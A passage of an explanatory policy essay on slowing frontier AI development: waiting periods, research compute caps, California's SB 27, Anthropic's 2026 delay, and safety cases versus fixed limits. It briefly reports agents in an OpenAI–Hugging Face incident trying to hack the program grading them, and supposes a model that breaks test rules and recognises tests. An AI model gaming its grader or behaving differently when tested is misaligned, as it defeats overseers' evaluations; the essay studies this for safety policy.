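Gan notes, citing the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that an early pause can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything. Chips accumulate during the pause, creating an overhang that lets the company cross the dangerous levels faster afterward. This result depends on the same assumption, that crossing those levels quickly adds no danger of its own. Critics of a sudden end to a pause dispute that assumption.

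## Waiting periods and caps on research compute

Anyone who wants slower progress needs a rule that a company can follow and outsiders can check. By December 2026, there were detailed proposals for two such rules. A waiting period bars a company from using a new model for capability research until some time after training. A compute cap limits how much of its computing power a company may use for capability research.

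### What a waiting period forbids

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for frontier AI that would include a waiting period. Companies could not use a new model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend this period substantially. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without people intervening or understanding what it does. AI companies have for years used models for simpler tasks, such as writing code that filters data.

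Anthropic is trying a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The trial is voluntary, so Anthropic can also shorten or end it.

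Other versions differ in what they allow during the waiting period and in when it starts. The proposal in Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) would ban all internal use except safety testing and further training of the model itself. California's SB 27, a bill described in *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is more permissive.

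| Version | Length of wait | Clock starts | Uses allowed during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | After training | Anything except capability research |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days at first | After training | Anything except improving future frontier models |
| Wang's proposal | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | When an auditor receives a fingerprint of the model | Safety testing and further training |
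| SB 27 | Not yet set | When the model's weights last changed | Training, evaluation, serving customers, safety and security |
| AI Futures Project's August proposal | About 9 months | After training | Anything except AI research |

The end of training is hard to pin down because developers save many intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and may keep adjusting the final one. Wang proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the exact weights, for each checkpoint it wants to use. This would prevent the developer from later claiming that the wait had begun earlier or swapping in a different model. Under SB 27, any change to the weights restarts the waiting period, so a company cannot finish a weak model, wait, and then improve it without waiting again. But a company that retrains a model to fix a safety problem also has to wait again before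 using it for research. Wang would let the auditor release a single checkpoint early in an emergency, for example if it could counter a model that was already causing damage.

A rule also has to define which models are new enough to require a waiting period. If it covers only large jumps in capability, a company could make many small improvements and never trigger it. Wang proposes comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its waiting period, so that small gains add up until they trigger the rule.

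All of these versions allow safety work during the wait, so staff have time to test the strongest model and can use it for at least some of the work on safeguards. Allowing this work also allows capability spillovers. SB 27 is meant to prevent them by barring the company from using what the model generates to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes. Someone then has to decide which safety results count as material improvements. Wang's stricter version mostly avoids that judgement, but it also keeps the best model out of most safety research.

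### Why research barely slows at first

During a waiting period, researchers keep using the previous model. If the new model is only slightly better at research, they lose little by waiting for it.

A simple calculation shows when this loss becomes large. Suppose AI does all the research, and let U be how useful the company's best model is for that research. U grows in proportion to the usefulness of the models actually in use, which are older by the length of the waiting period, w:

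dU/dt = k × U(t − w)

Here t is time and k sets the pace. Without a wait, U doubles at regular intervals. The table gives the doubling time in months for waits of different lengths.

| No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

A waiting period slows progress more when models are improving quickly. When they improve slowly, even a 90-day wait lengthens the time they take to double in usefulness by less than a third. If they would otherwise double in usefulness every month, a 60-day wait halves the pace. These numbers overstate the effect while people still do much of the research.

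### Forecasts for 14, 60 and 90 days

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much these waiting periods would delay AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the delays to two milestones. The first is full automation of AI research, which Lifland and colleagues defined in their November forecast as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence.

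| Waiting period | Milestone | Forecast delay | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
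| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The two sets of figures agree better than they seem to. Each new AI model's waiting period adds to the total delay, so later milestones slip further, and superintelligence is the last of the three. But the agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model.

Shorter waits also cause more delay per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days, compared with 2.1 days for each day of a 60-day wait.

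Lifland's forecasts are medians of wide ranges and rest on strong assumptions. The AI Futures Project expects AI research to be fully automated in 2027 if there is no slowdown. Lifland assumes that the 60–90 day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, and calls this generous. No law will start that soon. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, and Anthropic's trial covers only those that advance the frontier, so companies could improve their research models in smaller steps without waiting. The 14-day forecast assumes that the rule stays in place until AI reaches these milestones, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

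The forecasts depend even more on how quickly AI would otherwise improve. In *AI Takeoff*, Ron Bodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgement. The first is knowing which small experiments will still work at a larger scale, which AI can practise because the results are measurable. The second is knowing whether a better measurement reflects anything of real value. Bodkin assumed that AI would improve much more slowly at the second, and the model then put the automation of nearly all white-collar work in February 2029. When AI improved equally fast at both, the date was June 2027, 20 months earlier. That difference is several times the delay from a 90-day waiting period.

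If Bodkin's slower forecast is right, a waiting period would probably delay progress less at first, for the reason the calculation above shows, but there would also be more time even without one.

Nobody involved thinks 14 days is enough. Lifland considers it "non-negligible" and useful practice for a longer wait. Gould and Bostock point out that even a 60-day wait is far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) is much harsher. He had once compared Amodei's plans to driving through thick fog near a cliff and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, and now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He supposes, optimistically, that about six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extreme capabilities, in which case the 14-day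 waits would total 84 days if nobody works around them.

### Why six weeks can become three days

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Lifland's modelling puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The forecast assumes that the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

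The effect is small because staff can keep testing better algorithms and preparing better data while the run waits. When the run begins, it uses those improvements and produces a stronger model than it would have six weeks earlier. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime. If that model would have made research 6% faster, for example, the company would lose about two and a half days of progress over the six weeks. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, and Lifland didn't derive the forecast from them.

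Lifland calls the unused improvements a "software overhang". A 14-day waiting period would have a bigger effect than this six-week delay because it would apply to every new model, as long as the company kept it in place.

Delaying a run may still be worthwhile even if it barely slows capability progress, because it gives staff six weeks to prepare safeguards before the next model exists.

### How a compute cap would slow research

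A cap limits the research itself, because researchers need computing power to test ideas, train models and run the AI agents that increasingly do the work. A company with less computing power has to do less of each.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its compute for capability work. When it cuts that share to 20%, the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for safeguards and for research with little effect on capability each rise from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed compute earns money, which should make the cut easier to bear.

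The AI Futures Project's August proposal reached a similar result with minimums instead of a maximum. Under the proposal, companies might have to give at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving no more than 5% for capability research. An auditor can usually tell more easily whether a job served a customer than whether a research project was really about safety.

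Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of extremely fast progress in which AI improves AI) by a year. Their estimate assumes that such an explosion is otherwise close. A cap could hardly start in January without the companies' agreement.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If a company cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 15%, the compute for that research falls by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, growth restores the original amount in about 13 months. If total compute grows by about 180% a year, which is Bodkin's slower assumption, this takes about 17 months. The true delay could be shorter, because people would keep having good ideas, or longer, because weaker models would help less with research in the meantime.

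This also shows a weakness of capping a share. The company's research budget starts growing again as soon as it buys more chips, so a cap that stays at 15% delays progress but doesn't slow it permanently. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports this with a model in which the growth rate of AI time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grew half as fast, METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to 7.2 months. To get a lasting slowdown, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap or limit the absolute amount of compute. However, the model assumes that better software alone can't set off runaway progress, and the AI Futures Project fears that it could.

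#### Where the freed compute goes

Spillovers from safety research could offset part of a cap's effect. If the company in the example above gave all the freed compute to safety research, that research would use 55% of its compute. At the AI Futures Project's assumed ratio of one fifth, this would advance capabilities as much as another 11% used for capability research directly. The company's effective capability compute would then be 26%, and on the same six-month doubling, the delay would shrink from about 13 months to about eight.

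A company that gave the freed compute to customers would keep nearly the full delay but do less safety research. In Dean and Larsen's example, most of the freed compute goes to customers, which makes sense if the first aim is to gain time.

### Checking how a company uses its chips

A company under a cap has to prove that it is complying. Under Dean and Larsen's disclosure plan, the company logs and classifies its computing jobs, and a third-party auditor verifies the published totals. According to Lifland, the auditor has to check both that the visible chips are used as the company says and that there are no chips the auditor can't see.

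Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat. Besides mislabelled research, they worry most about compute outside the company's own records, such as work done by another firm. In a supplement on robust auditing, they argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat.

An error of 6% would matter a good deal under a low cap. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. In the 13-month example, the delay would then be about ten months. That would still be a substantial slowdown, so a cap can be useful without perfect enforcement. But the 6% figure is a claim about a system nobody has yet run in full at a frontier company, and it depends on people agreeing about which projects are capability research.

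Dean and Larsen want companies to first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks required by SB 53, a California law. Later, the figures would move to financial reports or another channel with real penalties for misreporting. They expect the threat of penalties to make boards and executives check the figures more carefully. It would help less against executives who lie or staff who hide work from executives.

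### Which brake works better

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) find that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They think the difference is small enough that advocates should push for whichever is more feasible, and they would combine the two if politics allowed. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long term.

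Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives another reason to favour caps. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy them more compute, and that once this extra compute is counted separately, AI's own share is below 50%. The calculation uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

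software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and AI. If labour stayed the same, cutting research compute from 66% to 15% of the company's total would reduce software progress to 51% of its previous pace. But a cap also covers the compute that runs AI agents, so labour would fall too. If it fell by the same proportion as compute, progress would drop to 23% of its previous pace. A waiting period reduces only labour. If researchers with a slightly older model got 5% less done, progress would slow by under 3%. A waiting period could slow progress much more as AI takes over more of the research, because the difference between the newest model and the last one could matter much more.

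Waiting periods and compute caps both fail if a company can do its capability research somewhere else, so both need limits on what it can buy from outside. If a waiting period covers only internal use, customers get the new model at once, and a start-up could use it for AI research and sell the results back to the company. Making customers wait as well would close this gap but keep the model from the public during the wait. Caps are more vulnerable than waiting periods to mislabelled research and to disputes over how to compare different chips.

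Lifland argues that waiting periods need almost the same accounting of compute as a cap, although they look easier to check. Auditors can compare a model's fingerprint with the date the company registered it, but they also have to know that none of the company's internal jobs use a restricted model, tell internal jobs from external ones, and look for research that enters through customers or other companies' models. Wang's ban on nearly all internal use would at least spare auditors from judging the purpose of each job.

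*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei would consider limits on research compute but prefers blocking the training or deployment of models that lack adequate safeguards, because this rewards companies for making their systems safer. A fixed cap or waiting period doesn't provide that incentive, but it also doesn't require anyone to decide how safe a model is, and it slows a company even if its safety tests are misleading.

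### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is a bill that would impose both a waiting period and a cap on research compute. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December 2026. It does not yet specify the length of the wait or the size of the cap. Both measures would take effect on 1 April 2027.

The rules would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and have trained a model with more than 10^25 computing operations. The cap would limit the share of their compute that these companies use for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. After each change to a frontier model's weights, the company would have to wait before using the model to automate that research.

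From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could slow progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. Companies would also have to publish reports on their models' capabilities, how they divide their compute, and how much employees think AI speeds up their work.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but criticise the bill in some detail. They say that, "quite optimistically", it might gain a year or so.

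Lifland and colleagues first object that the waiting period and the cap cover only models above 10^25 operations. Algorithms are improving so fast that a new model just below this threshold may do research better than a larger one several months old. A company could therefore switch to small new models and be barely affected by the waiting period, and it might escape the cap in the same way. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. This looks like the most urgent fix, since companies could use the workaround openly and would have more reason to use it as algorithms improve.

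Some of the other gaps are easier to fix by changing the bill's wording. The bill lets each company choose how to count operations, so a company with several types of chip could pick the method that gives the lowest count for its research. Start-ups could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the work would not count towards the developer's cap. The attorney general could seek fines for each day of a violation, up to the greater of $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue that the bill hasn't yet set. Whether the fines deter companies this large will depend on that percentage.

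Timing may be the hardest problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gives even odds that AI will fully automate AI research by May 2027, a month after the rules would start. His colleagues' median dates fall later that year. Companies would not need independent verification of their compute figures until October 2028, and the regulator would have no power to audit the figures itself before then. If those forecasts are roughly right, the first required checks would come about a year or more after the automation they were meant to slow.

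## When to stop: safety cases, fixed limits and Anthropic's delay of 2026

SB 27 would not apply before April 2027, so until then American companies mostly decide for themselves when to slow down. Anthropic is the most complete example of a developer making that decision. In February 2026 it gave up a promise to pause, and in November it postponed its next model.

### How Anthropic came to slow down

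Before February, Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors were doing. Under the policy that replaced this promise, if Anthropic has a significant lead, it must delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. This rule doesn't require it to wait if rivals are level with it.

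Amodei also asked for rules that would bind every company. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), in June he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

By September Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

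Amodei proposed three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted at once. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would need government help because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. The third was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He wanted companies to take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want companies to stop training models.

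On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate of a doubled pace, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Slow scaling requires acting on forecasts, since a developer that waits to see the speed-up in its models may notice it one model too late.

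### What Anthropic held back

Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. Anthropic had placed separate restrictions on different stages of a model's life cycle. Some news reports called the delay a pause on releasing the next model, but Anthropic hasn't trained that model yet.

| What Anthropic restricted | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model, planned for November | January at the earliest, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
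| General release of new frontier models | When the classifiers that block misuse are good enough |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | After more testing and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Use of new frontier models in capability research | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models efficiently, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. This could slow capability research more than postponing one training run does, because the people who would have spent the six weeks improving the run are now working on safety. But they are also experts in making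 models more capable, so their work may have larger capability spillovers than most safety work.

Anthropic announced the delay at a conspicuous time, after its shares had begun trading on 19 November. Its public offering raised $81 billion and was the largest on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. Investors apparently didn't expect the delay to cost the company much, although one day's price is weak evidence. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

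#### The standard for starting the run

Amodei said that when Anthropic decided to delay, it did not meet the standard of alignment and security it had set for training its next generation of models. Security here means protecting the model's weights from theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

He did not say what the standard requires, how far short of it Anthropic was in November or how the company will know that it has caught up. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether six weeks is a realistic estimate of how long the work will take or just a delay the company could accept. Anthropic will judge its own progress, and it could start the run in January after a modest improvement without breaking any public promise.

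The embedded evaluators could make this more credible. Johnson names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. If Anthropic had given them the standard in writing in November, they could say in January whether the company had met it or lowered it. This would not require publishing details that might help a thief.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. Whistleblowers might expose an outright lie, but they would have nothing to expose if a company delayed a run it wasn't ready to start. Records of how Anthropic used its chips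 before and after November would be better evidence.

### Anthropic's reasoning and its critics

Amodei defends building frontier models at all with an argument he calls a "Race to the Top", which is that if a leading company shows a safety practice is possible, others will copy it. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join, and that those companies almost always became more interested in those practices. He admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field.

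He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he expects great benefits from it. He also believes companies can build it safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, critics published a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on the grounds that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers.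 The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so the statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for slowing down. On 19 November, more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. One of the speakers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over safety.

The delay addresses part of this criticism, since Anthropic held back a model when its policy may not have required it to. But it doesn't restore the promise the company gave up in February, under which outsiders could have said in advance which test results should lead to a pause, rather than learning about a pause when the chief executive announces it.

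Other critics think Anthropic misjudges the problem itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Amodei believes that competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz agrees that this is largely true of today's systems, but thinks even the industry's best practices are badly inadequate for superintelligence. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's rivals are copying its speed along with safeguards that won't be good enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and favors pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

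CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers the company's plan from its actions. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then use its lead for alignment research before building superintelligence. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month by then, but also lists points in Anthropic's favour, including that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

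If CA23 is right, Anthropic's plan, like slow scaling, aims for the highest controllable level, but it leaves almost no time to find that level along the way. A company that builds the most capable system it thinks it can control leaves no safety margin, so the formula for the limit gives a 50% chance that it has gone too far.

### Blocking a model when its safety case fails

Amodei's preferred law would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use, through a defined administrative process, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. He suggests that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted.

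One way to make such decisions is to require a safety case, in which the company argues that a model won't cause serious harm or escape control. Outside auditors examine the argument, and if they find it unconvincing, the company has to stop until it has dealt with their objections.

Requiring a safety case reverses the burden of proof in Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. An unclear result lets the developer continue under that scheme, but it should stop a developer that needs a safety case, because the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe. The difference has become more important as models have got better at recognising tests.

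Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, defended pauses of this kind in 2023. If the leading company reaches a capability threshold and can't show that its model is safe, it has to wait, and rivals that catch up have to wait at the same point. If regulators have set the threshold low enough, none of the waiting companies has a dangerous model. The first to solve the safety problem can continue to the next threshold, so each has a commercial reason to work on it.

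The scheme needs a rule that binds every company. Hubinger expected voluntary promises to lead to one, because governments find it easy to act when most companies have accepted a standard and a few reckless ones have not. Anthropic made this harder in February when it withdrew from part of such a standard that it had accepted.

### Westover's case for fixed limits first

Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project thinks this approach would fail if governments adopted it now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) imagines a magic box that always correctly shows whether using a model in a particular way would directly cause harm. Westover argues that even with this box, blocking only the harmful uses would be a poor way to set the pace.

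One problem is that a company close to building a dangerous model already has the algorithms for it, and someone with fewer scruples could steal them before there is a model to block. Another is that the rule takes effect only when the danger is near, and stopping may then take longer than planned. A promise to stop later is also hard for other countries to believe, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious. And if the stop comes without warning, diplomats may have too little time to reach an agreement.

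The rule could even make danger harder to detect. If bad behaviour in a test can stop a company's work, the company has a reason to avoid rigorous tests and to keep its models away from customers who might discover problems. The public would then know less about what AI can do.

According to Westover, nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, so companies would do what they would have done anyway, but with official approval. Vague standards would also make it easier to favour one company over another.

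Westover would therefore start with limits that don't depend on a model's test results. One option is to bar models less than six months old from AI research. Another is to allow only models made before February 2026. A third is to limit the compute for AI research to a tenth of what companies have at the end of 2026, or to zero. Companies would use the time to protect themselves against theft by foreign governments and do safety research with small spillovers, while researchers developed a better science of risk assessment. Governments would then use that science to set the pace.

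Two events in 2026 support Westover's worries. OpenAI's warning about Astra's hacking ability came too late to keep the model below the critical threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic placed itself just short of its own early-warning threshold, and METR later judged that the report had understated the acceleration. This can happen without dishonesty, because when the evidence allows a range of answers, a company under pressure will tend to settle on one that lets it continue.

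The complaint about ignoring theft applies mainly to rules that cover only deployment. It applies less to Amodei's proposal, which would have companies assess security before training starts, or to Anthropic's decision to delay its run, which was partly meant to protect the weights. But an assessment before training has to rely on a forecast, because there is no model to test yet.

### What fixed limits leave out

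A fixed limit doesn't depend on how dangerous a particular model is, so a company with excellent safeguards waits as long as a careless one. It also delays harmless work. A model that designs better batteries may arrive months late because its developer couldn't use the latest AI to build it, even if nobody doubted the safety of either system.

The limit can also be too lenient. If the 90-day waiting period ends and the developer still doesn't understand why its model behaved strangely, the rule lets it go ahead. Dean and Larsen think the year their compute cap might gain would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to put something more durable in place.

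Fixed limits also require difficult judgements, such as which projects count as capability research, though these are easier than deciding whether a model is safe.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, understands pacing as going faster when institutions can cope and slower when they can't. A fixed numerical limit doesn't adjust in this way. Leicht also thinks every available mechanism is flawed, and that policymakers will choose a bad one in a crisis unless people work out the details beforehand.

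Westover acknowledges that requiring safety cases could also slow AI too much. If auditors insisted on a standard of proof that nobody can meet, the requirement would become an indefinite ban. The same rule could therefore be much too weak or much too strict, depending on who applied it. Lifland accepts that contested judgements are unavoidable for now but would still let governments block a model, because the alternative is to trust the companies' own judgement.

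### One model with ambiguous results

Suppose a company has trained a new model. The model broke the rules of its test environment in 2% of runs, compared with 8% for the previous model, but in 90% of runs it mentioned that it might be in a test. A team of attackers got past the safeguards in 3 of 100 attempts, and engineers have since fixed the weaknesses they used. The company can describe this as a safer model with repaired safeguards, but an auditor could equally describe it as a model that notices tests and has safeguards that have failed before.

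If the company has to prove its case, it can't use the model until it finds evidence showing whether the model has better aims or is better at detecting tests, which could take weeks or years. If the auditors want only a reasonable argument, they might approve the model immediately. With a 90-day waiting period, staff can use the model for capability research from day 91 and no earlier, whether or not anyone has explained the results.

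To compare the rules using invented numbers, suppose that 20% of models with results like these are dangerous. A good review catches 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks 20% of the safe ones. A review under commercial pressure catches 30% and wrongly blocks 5%. During a 90-day wait, staff find and fix the problem in 40% of the dangerous models. The table gives shares of all such models, both dangerous and safe.

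| Rule | Dangerous models that go into use | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Good review | 6% | 16%, for as long as the evidence is unclear |
| Review under pressure | 14% | 4%, for as long as the evidence is unclear |
| 90-day wait | 12% | 80%, for 90 days |
| 90-day wait, then good review | 3.6% | 80% for 90 days, of which 16% for longer |
| 90-day wait, then review under pressure | 8.4% | 80% for 90 days, of which 4% for longer |

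The good review lets through half as many dangerous models as the wait does and holds back far fewer safe ones. The review under pressure lets through more dangerous models than the wait. With these assumptions, a review is safer than a wait if it catches more than 40% of the dangerous models, the share that staff would fix during the wait. Amodei and Westover can therefore disagree about the rule solely because they expect different things of the reviewers.

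The review also has to work against repeated attempts, because a company that fails can make a few superficial changes and apply again. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, it has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. About 13% of all models would then be both dangerous and in use, slightly more than with the wait alone. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since auditors would remember their earlier objections, but auditors would also grow tired of causing the delay.

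Combining the rules gives the best result in the table, partly because the example assumes that auditors are as likely to catch problems that staff missed as any other problems. The wait could also improve the review by giving auditors time to run more tests. Wang would lengthen the wait as models became more capable, because some problems appear only when many agents work together or when one agent works for a long time.

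Nobody knows the detection rate for a model like this. It may well be low when testing for bad aims, because recent models so often suspect a test. For capability research inside the company, it therefore seems right for now to follow Westover's order, in which fixed limits come first and good test results don't shorten them until auditors have a record of being right. Bad results should still be able to lengthen them. Amodei's proposed waiting period already works this way, since an agency could extend it.

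Public release is different when the main danger is misuse, because people can attack a misuse classifier and count how often they succeed. The result depends much less on any hidden goals the model may have. Anthropic decided to hold back general releases until its classifiers improve, and auditors could check that condition today if the company published its target for the attack success rate.

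## Whether one developer or country can afford to go slowly

A waiting period or a compute cap slows only the companies that accept it. Their rivals can use the time to catch up, which is the most common objection to going slowly.

### The competitive objection

If a careful company slows down and its rivals don't, a less careful company will eventually have the most capable model and attract more of the customers, investors and researchers. The careful company will then have less money for safety research and less influence on how the industry behaves. Dangerous capabilities will arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway, but a less careful company will develop them first, so the total risk may rise.

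Whether slowing down raises the chance of catastrophe depends partly on how the delay compares with the developer's lead. In an invented example, a careful company is 12 months from a dangerous level of capability and its rival is four months behind. If the careful company gets there first at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and safety research halves that chance for every eight months of delay. If the rival gets there first, the chance is 40%. Whichever company is first settles the outcome, either by causing a catastrophe or by using its system to protect people from later ones.

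| What happens | First to arrive | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The careful company goes at full speed | Careful company, month 12 | 20% |
| It delays by three months | Careful company, month 15 | 15% |
| It goes at half speed | Rival, month 16 | 40% |
| Both go at half speed | Careful company, month 24 | 7% |

Carlsmith calls a delay that fits within the lead "burning a lead", and one that doesn't "dropping out of the race". In the example, burning the lead helps a little, dropping out doubles the risk, and slowing down together helps most.

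The example assumes that the first company can protect everyone from the second. If it can't, and each company's system has an independent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 52% when both companies go at full speed and 44% when only the careful one slows down. The objection is therefore weaker in that case.

### What employees of AI companies asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The statement now has 1,386 signers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

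They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. In a personal comment, Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad version of it could make things worse.

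The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Asking for tools requires little of their employers, so the statement is better evidence that people inside the companies are worried than that the companies would accept a limit.

Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, say companies would also have to agree on what counts as going slowly and how to check it. The government would then have to make the agreement binding on any company that refused it and remove legal barriers, since antitrust law may forbid competitors to coordinate. Leicht thinks almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer refused. As of mid-September, President Trump had shown no interest in helping, and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

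Later that month, Trump and technology executives agreed to an accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But according to Amodei, the accord also recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

### How far American computing power stretches the lead

If American companies all slowed down, their main rivals would be Chinese. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought) that the United States has enough of a lead to do this, because its main advantage is that it has about nine times as much computing power as China. In research, it is only a few months ahead.

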